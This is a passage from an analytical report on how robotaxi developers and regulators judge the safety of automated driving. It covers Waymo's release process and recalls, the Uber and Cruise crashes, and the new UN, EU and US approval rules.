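| | Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit a weakness, and how much harm they could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether requirements have passed their tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
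| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Results against a benchmark driver when another road user causes a conflict |
| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | Scores on traffic-law tests, and rates of violations or successes |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
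| | High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Finding and tracking problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | New risks from cars in service, and whether to suspend some or all of them |

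Some of these criteria bear on disputes about acceptable risk. One benchmark for collision avoidance is a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict, a stricter comparison than the average driver in Waymo's published crash statistics. The criterion on vulnerable road users could show that a fleet is safer overall but worse for pedestrians.

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources, so senior staff weigh the results together. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator is seldom decisive, although single events have blocked releases and restricted cars already in service. This flexibility helps because a rigid veto could keep older and more dangerous software on the road. But it also means that a good predicted crash rate could outweigh poor compliance with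 one traffic law. Waymo could set minimum scores that no other result can offset for a few behaviours, such as stopping for school buses, and keep its discretion over the rest.

The release decision involves three tiers of people. Each method has an owner, who runs the evaluation and reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. The board can attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operating domain, capping the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in a city with more uncertain weather, or releasing the software in stages.

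A separate team writes the safety case, so that the people who run the methods aren't the only ones judging them. Another reviewer checks for bias. All of these people work inside the company.

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Without the targets and the results, outsiders cannot tell how narrowly a release passed or whether the board overruled a worried engineer. The work of remote staff is equally hard to see. US Senator Markey (2026), who questioned several companies about this work, called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

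Regulators can demand more information. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent during an investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for the processes that can lead to grounding the fleet, the criteria that remote staff use, and the number of times each car has met a stopped school bus. With that number, NHTSA could calculate a rate of violations instead of only listing them.

### Uber in Tempe

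The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found serious technical faults in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. The developers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. To prevent hard braking for false alarms, they had also made the software suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. That second began 1.2 seconds before the impact.

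Uber relied on the operator to make up for such faults, but the operator was watching a television show on a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

In October 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash, its system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety.

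A one-second delay might have been tolerable in a test vehicle with two attentive people and Volvo's braking system as a backup. But Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's system, so a pedestrian's life depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. Proper change control would have made Uber reconsider the delay when it removed the second operator. After the crash, Uber eliminated the delay, switched Volvo's system back on and returned to two operators, none of which required better pedestrian detection.

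The NTSB recommended that Uber finish putting a safety management system in place. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

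The technical fault was in the car's fallback response after a crash. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to clear the lane, as it normally would after one. The car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would have found a fault that rare, so the company's response to the first case mattered a great deal.

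Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings Cruise staff played a video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the vehicle's first stop. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

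Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive. Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025) reports that the company later admitted trying to influence NHTSA's inquiry with a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. That admission is harder to reconcile with an innocent explanation.

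This concealment affected safety as well as trust. Cruise's other cars, which had the same faulty response to a collision, carried passengers for more than three weeks after the crash. If regulators had seen the whole video on the first day, they could have asked then whether those cars would also drive on with someone underneath. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

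Uber lacked much of a safety management system. Cruise had recordings, engineers who quickly understood them, and meetings with the authorities within a day, but the information did not lead it to decide to stop.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a release dated 20 August that changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. The software is designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car.

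Either function would make sense alone, and the feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before. The error came from combining them, so this was a failure of change control as much as of driving. The error also supports an objection Koopman raised in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* before he knew the cause. He argued that if the behaviour was new, Waymo's earlier miles had not predicted how the new software would drive around school buses.

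Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy*, a summary of its criteria, that it applies the same rigorous analysis to safety-relevant software updates as to its first release. It doesn't publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the August release had a target for stopped school buses.

The recall report gives dates for each step:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
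| 22 September | Field monitoring records the first known event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |

Waymo's monitoring recorded the problem within about a week of the wide release, without outside help, although nobody recognised the event's importance until later. The fix took 44 days to reach the first cars and 56 to reach the last. In the meantime the company received 12 citations that it links to the fault, but no car hit anyone.

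The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children board and leave buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so. It had not, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "The Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers who are ticketed tend not to reoffend.

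The fixes were not sufficient. By mid-January Austin had counted 24 violations, including one on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car in the 12 January case was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

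The November fix could not have prevented this, because the mistake came from the remote assistant, whom Waymo had added as a safeguard. The car had correctly stopped before it requested help. A better rule might let an assistant tell a stopped car to keep waiting, but require stronger evidence before the assistant can send it past a possible school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and Talk1370 reports that the agency added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation.

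### Were human drivers worse?

Waymo's chief safety officer defended its cars, saying he was confident that they were safer than human drivers around school buses, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

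Those totals are weak evidence, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither side has published the number of buses that Waymo's cars encountered, which NHTSA requested, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates of illegal passing when it decided on the recall. That comparison should not have settled whether to keep driving, because a careful and competent driver does not pass a bus while children are boarding, however many other drivers do. If Waymo had accepted the remedy Austin requested, it would also have lost only a few hours of service a day in one area.

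In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In autumn 2025 it received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate it would have received roughly 30 in the school weeks since March, so if enforcement has stayed the same, the later changes, made several months after Waymo first considered the problem fixed, probably worked.

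### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo reacted much faster to the flood of April 2026. NHTSA's filing shows that on the day of the event the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, and that the Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo can therefore limit its fleet before it has a technical fix. Keeping cars off a few roads in bad weather may have cost it less than giving up the school run.

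Waymo's record on closed freeway lanes is worse. According to NHTSA's filing, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix construction-zone events on 20 April, nine days after the first one. Waymo recalled the cars, but they had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt, and the causes may have differed from those in Phoenix.

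California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo paused freeway driving elsewhere only after the ban. So either its threshold for leaving the freeways was higher than eight incidents in just over five weeks, or it had no threshold, or nobody applied it. Waymo's SMS should have taken the cars off the freeways to protect workers in closed lanes, but the regulator had to do it.

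### The warning about first responders

On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. On that view, developers' specifications should have covered them from the start.

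The letter named no companies or incidents (Carrier Management, 2026), so it doesn't show which fleets were worst or whether the rate per mile was rising. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers, including a police officer responding to a mass shooting, had to take control of Waymo cars themselves.

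This correction was slow. San Francisco had reported dozens of such incidents by 2024, so every developer had at least two years' notice. The delay may be partly due to what companies measure. None of Waymo's twelve published criteria mentions emergency services by name. The criterion on impeded progress covers delays to other vehicles, but unless the company gives extra weight to ambulances, blocking one for 30 seconds counts the same as blocking a delivery van for 30 seconds.

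The regulator's position was mixed. The letter asked developers to meet NHTSA by the end of July but specified no penalties. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the administration was at the same time loosening federal rules to speed up deployment.

In November a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo also issued a software recall for junctions where people direct traffic by hand, after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The update came four months after the federal warning.

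### Do audited processes make cars safer?

An auditor can confirm that a company has a risk register, a safety board and minutes of its meetings, but its cars may still be dangerous. Waymo had a field safety committee, a release gate and an independent team writing its safety case, and its cars still passed stopped school buses. The objection to relying on process audits is correct, though incomplete, because no audit of a process can show that a network detects pedestrians.

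Research from other industries gives limited support for safety management systems (SMSs). Matthew Thomas reviewed this research for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012). Organisations that put effort into their systems tended to have better safety records, but few of the studies used objective measures, and researchers disagreed about which parts of an SMS mattered. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have both a good SMS and few accidents, without one causing the other.

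Better evidence would show whether the process produces correct results. Waymo predicts the collision rate before each release and can compare the prediction with what happened afterwards. Suppose a company gives a 90% range for each of 20 releases. If its methods are sound, about 18 of the observed rates should fall inside their ranges. If only 12 do, the company is overconfident, even if its paperwork is in order. Waymo says it makes such comparisons, and it publishes the observed rates. If it also published its predictions before each release, outsiders could judge the release gate by the accuracy of those predictions.

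Auditors could measure field monitoring in a similar way. Suppose cameras on school buses record 20 illegal passes, and the company's own monitoring has logged 15. If 12 events appear in both lists, the monitoring found 12 of the 20 that the cameras caught, or 60%. If the two methods miss events independently, the total number is about

15 × 20 / 12 = 25

so two events escaped both. The estimate will be too low if some buses are hard for everyone to see, such as those on unlit roads where neither the company nor the cameras capture a clear image. Even so, an auditor learns more from this than from reading the monitoring procedure. Austin has suitable cameras. According to Koopman, reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car.

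Correction needs its own measure, the rate of violations per encounter before and after each fix. Waymo would probably have done well on detecting the school-bus fault and badly on correcting it, and a single verdict on its SMS would hide that difference. Measurement also has to continue after the company closes the issue. The remote assistant in Michigan sent a car past another bus eight weeks after the August fault was removed from the software.

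## How do regulators approve a system without a full specification?

Recalls deal with faults that appear once a car is on the road, but many countries also require official approval before the car goes on sale. For ordinary parts, the decision is simple. One brake test for passenger cars under UN Regulation 13-H requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. A second laboratory testing the same car would get nearly the same result, and neither laboratory would have to trust the manufacturer.

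A regulator can examine a manufacturer's argument that its self-driving car is safe enough and decide whether the evidence supports it, since nobody can write a test that covers every pedestrian the car might meet in a city. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted this approach in two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, lists twelve votes for the GTR, including those of the US, China and the EU, and three abstentions. Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs).

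It is harder for an authority to refuse approval when approval depends on a safety argument. An inspector can reject a brake by measuring it, but to reject a safety argument, the inspector has to find a claim in the manufacturer's file that the evidence doesn't support.

### When the UN rules take effect

The two texts have the same technical basis but different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulations belong to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A UN Regulation is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. GTRs belong to a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada. Each member decides whether and how to put a GTR into its own law.

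Reports give different start dates. According to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*, the global regulation was expected to take effect immediately on adoption. It entered the UN's registry on 24 June, but that alone does not oblige manufacturers to do anything. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should now start a process to adopt some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

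As of early December 2026, no authority could approve a car under Regulation 185 because it had not yet entered into force. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month" for the new rules to enter into force, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

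The forum is also preparing guidance on interpreting both texts. It may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). For about two months, the first applicants under Regulation 185 may therefore have only draft guidance on rules that already apply.

### What the manufacturer submits

To get approval under Regulation 185, the company behind the imaginary robotaxi must have a safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and the authority audits it. The company also submits evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

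Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation allows thousands of repetitions, a track test uses the real cameras and brakes, and public roads expose the car to events that nobody scripted. If the simulated car stops in 9 metres and the real one needs 12, the company has to correct the simulator before anyone can rely much on its results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one of the last changes to the GTR added a duty to document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limitations.

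The safety case connects this evidence to the claim that the car is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, the standard Britain has also chosen. It describes what the car does when something fails, such as switching to a second system or stopping.

The drafters had the same difficulty as the engineers who tried to define a pedestrian. In May an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some of the other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects (GlobalAutoRegs). The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question. With a pass/fail test, this gap would have delayed the whole regulation, but under the draft the manufacturer can define which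 animals matter on its roads, and the authority can disagree with that definition.

### How the authority checks the argument

The authority can also run its own tests, which the UN texts call confirmatory tests. In a proposal from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explains that an assessor might choose these tests based on the description of the system, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual as long as the simulator can handle the chosen scenario.

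These tests say little about rare failures. Suppose the company claims that its car fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The true figure is one in 1,000. If the authority runs the scenario 100 times, the chance that it sees even one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or less than 10%. Even a car that fails once in 100 encounters would get through without a failure more than a third of the time.

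SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed the more modest purpose of verifying that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate (GlobalAutoRegs). A hundred tests can do that reasonably well. If the company reports that its car always stops at least two metres short of the dummy, and the authority measures half a metre, the report is wrong even though the car didn't hit the dummy.

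The authority can learn more by looking for situations that the company left out. If the company never tested its system on people standing in front of striped shutters, ten such tests may reveal more than a thousand on an empty crossing. SAE also proposed letting assessors name missing scenarios and request evidence on them, under protocols agreed with the manufacturer (GlobalAutoRegs). Agreeing on the protocol keeps the tests fair, but it also lets the company know what to prepare for.

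A failed confirmatory test need not end the application. Under guidance proposed in August and published by UNECE, the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the tests. The manufacturer develops a remedy if it gets the same result; otherwise, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree what to do next. This is sensible for a learned system, because a slight change in lighting can alter the outcome. But a company with more engineers and a better simulator than the authority has an advantage in that discussion.

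In September, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The working group will take up such problems in a second phase, planned for 2026 to 2028.

### Reporting after approval

Because approval leaves so much open, the manufacturer must keep supplying evidence once the cars are in service. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three tiers of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The draft guidance includes thresholds for what counts as critical (GlobalAutoRegs). Cars must also store data about such events, including images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after.

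If regulators relied on crash reports alone, they would learn of problems too late, for the same reasons a company would. The European Commission has tested whether measurements of ordinary driving could give an earlier warning, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front could be used to identify the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83% of the time. The results are useful for comparing fleets, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms based on either measure would be false.

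In October the Commission also proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). It is surprising that this was left for the second phase, because Cruise's cars kept running for three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

### Europe's narrower rules

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself.

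The manufacturer sets the operational design domain and the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. Under the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets that figure. A fleet of 1,500 cars running day and night would take more than two years to accumulate those hours.

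The company therefore has to use other evidence to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The imaginary fleet that injured fewer people overall but more pedestrians would meet the overall requirement but should fail the scenario requirement, provided someone had defined the scenarios in which it hits pedestrians.

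The authority assesses the argument with "spot checks" to establish that the reasoning is understandable, logical and reflected in the vehicle. It then tests selected functions on a track and in traffic, and simulates faults in individual units. The certificate for the safety management system is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer retains possession of its confidential analysis but must let inspectors examine it, for example at the manufacturer's offices.

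Until this year EU law limited all these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit, starting with valet parking. The rules for valet parking are much more like a brake test. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in its path. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

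Even here, the company supplies part of the specification. The test object is the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If a company chose a standing child one metre tall, the basic tests would not show whether the car stops for a crawling toddler. The authority can ask for additional scenarios, but it would include this one only if someone there thought of it.

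### Self-certification in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a car before sale, but it investigates defects afterwards and can require a recall. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so manufacturers do not have to certify that the car recognises pedestrians.

| | UN Regulation 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal law |
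|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Expected around 30 January 2027 | September 2022 | Already in force |
| Before release | Authority approves the system | Authority approves the system | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle |
| Standard for driving | Competent and careful human driver | No more risk than comparable manual driving | None specific to automated driving |
| Who has to prove what | Manufacturer must show that the system is safe | Manufacturer must show that the system is safe | To force a recall, NHTSA must show a defect or a breach of a standard |

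The last row matters most when there is little evidence. A European authority can refuse approval because nobody has tested the detector in real fog, whereas NHTSA would normally have to wait for signs that the car drives dangerously in fog.

Much of the federal work in 2025 and 2026 has concerned obstacles to unusual vehicle designs. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to such vehicles. In September 2025, the agency announced that it would amend the standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights for cars without manual controls. A robotaxi has no driver who needs a clear windscreen, but amending the wiper standard does not show that the car's cameras work in the rain.

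NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, road works and emergency responders. Comments are open until the end of July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The agency plans to renew its crash reporting rules with what it calls streamlined requirements. Because the US voted for the GTR in Geneva, NHTSA should also start considering a binding version, but the vote doesn't commit it to write one.

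Consumer Reports warned in February that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the US simply added them to self-certification. It asked for independent assessment and for companies to report their mileage. In a survey it commissioned, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Such a test could at least keep vehicles with the worst detectors off the road.

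One advantage of the American system is that the regulator publishes details of failures. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, NHTSA published the date of the faulty release, the dates of the fix and an explanation of the cause, so outsiders could reconstruct what went wrong. A European authority may see much more before a car goes on sale, but most of what it sees stays in the manufacturer's files.

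### A laboratory on public roads

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European system approves automated vehicles without first resolving the uncertainty about them. Eriksson starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning produces models too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth kind, behaviour that arises only when a vehicle meets people in an open environment, which inspectors would not find even if they had all the code and understood it.

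Regulators have responded by restricting where the vehicles operate, testing how the whole vehicle behaves instead of how its parts work, and doing much of the assessment on public roads and after release. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory", while regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology.

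This seems right as a description. Regulation 185 will rely on in-service reports because its drafters don't expect approval to settle whether a system is safe. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, makes much the same point from a friendlier position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

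No approval system resolves all uncertainty beforehand. Regulators approve medicines after trials on a few thousand people, although a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably appear only in general use. Teenagers get driving licences after a test of less than an hour. If regulators required certainty first, they could never approve an automated car, because much of the evidence can come only from driving on public roads.

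That reply justifies only some experiments. A medical trial has a limited number of subjects, who agree to take part, and a committee that can stop it. Ideally, the researchers also publish the results even when they are bad. The EU's registration limit similarly restricts how many people are exposed to a new type of car. Suppose the car has a hidden fault that seriously injures someone every 10 million km, and each car drives 60,000 km a year. A fleet of 1,500 would injure about nine people in its first year, while a fleet of 150,000 would injure about 900. The authority can also withdraw its approval, which resembles stopping a trial.

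Pedestrians cannot give individual consent, and the results go mostly to authorities rather than the public. Regulators can do little about consent, but they could publish the results. Eriksson's objection is therefore strongest against lifting limits on fleet size before outsiders have seen how the small fleet performed. It is weaker against valet parking, where the cars are slow and the tests cover more of what can happen.

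### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary, so the system falls outside both Regulation 185 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. UN Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, covers systems of this kind (UNECE).

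Tesla had said in 2025 that it would also need exemptions, because Regulation 171 did not provide for everything its system does. Article 39 of the EU's main vehicle regulation allows such exemptions. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) explains RDW's general approach to these cases without naming Tesla. An end-to-end system might not comply with Regulation 171 because engineers can't always hold it to specific limits, and because repeated tests may give different results.

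To get an exemption, the manufacturer has to explain why its technology is incompatible with the rules, describe the measures that make it at least as safe as a system that complies, and present test results to prove it. RDW then checks the simulator, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and audits the organisation. It also examines the system's driving behaviour and asks for statistically relevant evidence. After approval, it continues to monitor the system and assesses how software updates affect the exemptions.

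The formal requirements are demanding, but outsiders have not seen all the safety data behind the Tesla approval, and Sweden and road-safety groups objected to the decision. Such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can accept it on their own roads or wait for an EU-level decision, so Sweden's objection has practical consequences.

The missing data matter more for a supervised system than for a driverless one, because a supervised system's crash record depends on both the software and the driver. Suppose a supervised system has one crash every 5 million km, and drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes. The software then makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 km. If drivers grow used to the system and correct only 98 of every 100, the crash rate doubles, although the software hasn't changed. Crash rates measured with trained test drivers,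 or in the first few months of ownership, could therefore be much lower than the rate among commuters who have used the system for two years.

The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels road-safety group, makes a similar argument about assisted driving in general. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, it cites decades of research showing that automation encourages complacency and slows people's reactions. It also complains that no central European authority is responsible for finding systemic risks, as agencies are in aviation, rail and shipping. Each manufacturer may learn from its own fleet, but nobody else can compare results across manufacturers.

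Tesla can reasonably object to publishing its source code or raw video, because they would help competitors and could identify people on the street. Those reasons don't apply to a table showing how far the cars drove with the system active, on which types of road, and how many crashes and driver interventions occurred. RDW could also publish the list of exemptions and its reasons for judging each one equally safe. Without some of this, a Swedish official asked to accept the approval has to rely largely on RDW's competence.

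### Could an authority refute a manufacturer's argument?

Outsiders have overturned an official approval before. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the software detected the test and reduced pollution during it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted instruments to ordinary cars, drove them on the road and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit in one model. To do this they needed a car, the instruments and a published limit to compare with their results.

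A safety case for automated driving is harder to refute. If a car causes one serious injury every 10 million km on average, researchers could drive a hired one for years and learn almost nothing about that rate. They need data from the whole fleet, which usually only the manufacturer has.

An authority has better access, but far fewer people than the company it is assessing. Suppose 500 engineers have worked on a system for three years, and ten officials have six months to assess it. The officials have five person-years to review 1,500 person-years of work, so they can't repeat it and instead check a sample. If the safety case contains 1,000 pieces of evidence, of which five have serious flaws, a random check of 50 has only about a 23% chance of finding any of the five. If 100 were flawed, as might happen at a careless company, the same check would almost certainly find at least one. To catch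 a single important mistake by a careful company, officials have to start with the claims that would lead to the most harm if they were false.

Regulators also need to understand the system. Japan told the UN working group in October that end-to-end models give limited insight into their decisions, are hard to test reproducibly and make the cause of an accident difficult to find (GlobalAutoRegs). It proposed working out which new requirements these models need. The Netherlands instead proposed an audited management system for AI, so that authorities would not have to test the AI in each product or renew approval for each model update. This would save them a great deal of work, but they should keep the power to test any update that changes how a car behaves around people. Waymo has an elaborate release process, and its cars still drove past stopped school buses after its August 2025 update.

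Mutual recognition makes the first assessment more important. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to those that receive another country's approval, Britain answered that it would apply only to the authority that grants the approval (GlobalAutoRegs). A small country can therefore accept a car without specialists of its own. But one authority's mistake can spread to every country that recognises the approval, and a company may prefer to apply where it expects the fewest difficult questions.

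Gouweleeuw and Mostert recommend that the authority, the test organisation and the manufacturer cooperate closely as early as possible. Early contact gives officials time to learn how the system works, but after two years of meetings they may find it hard to reject an argument they helped to shape. To guard against this, the authority could write down at the start which results would make it refuse approval, and have officials who took no part in the meetings compare the final evidence with that list. It could publish the list even if the data stayed confidential.

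## Does the approach work for robots that share space with people?

For decades, factory engineers fenced off their robots, which nobody can do with a city. A welding robot, for example, repeats the same movements all day inside a steel fence. If someone opens the gate, a switch cuts power to the motors and brakes lock the joints in place.

The fence around a factory robot works like an operational design domain that nobody can enter by mistake. The robot has only one task, so engineers can list most of what might go wrong, and it can stop at any moment, which gives them a simple fallback. Errors by a learned component inside the fence, such as a camera system picking the wrong part out of a bin, may lose the factory a part but seldom endanger anyone.

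Robots that work beside people operate without a safety fence. Humanoids may also have no safe way to stop, and robots that follow spoken instructions have no fixed task.

### Limits on contact force

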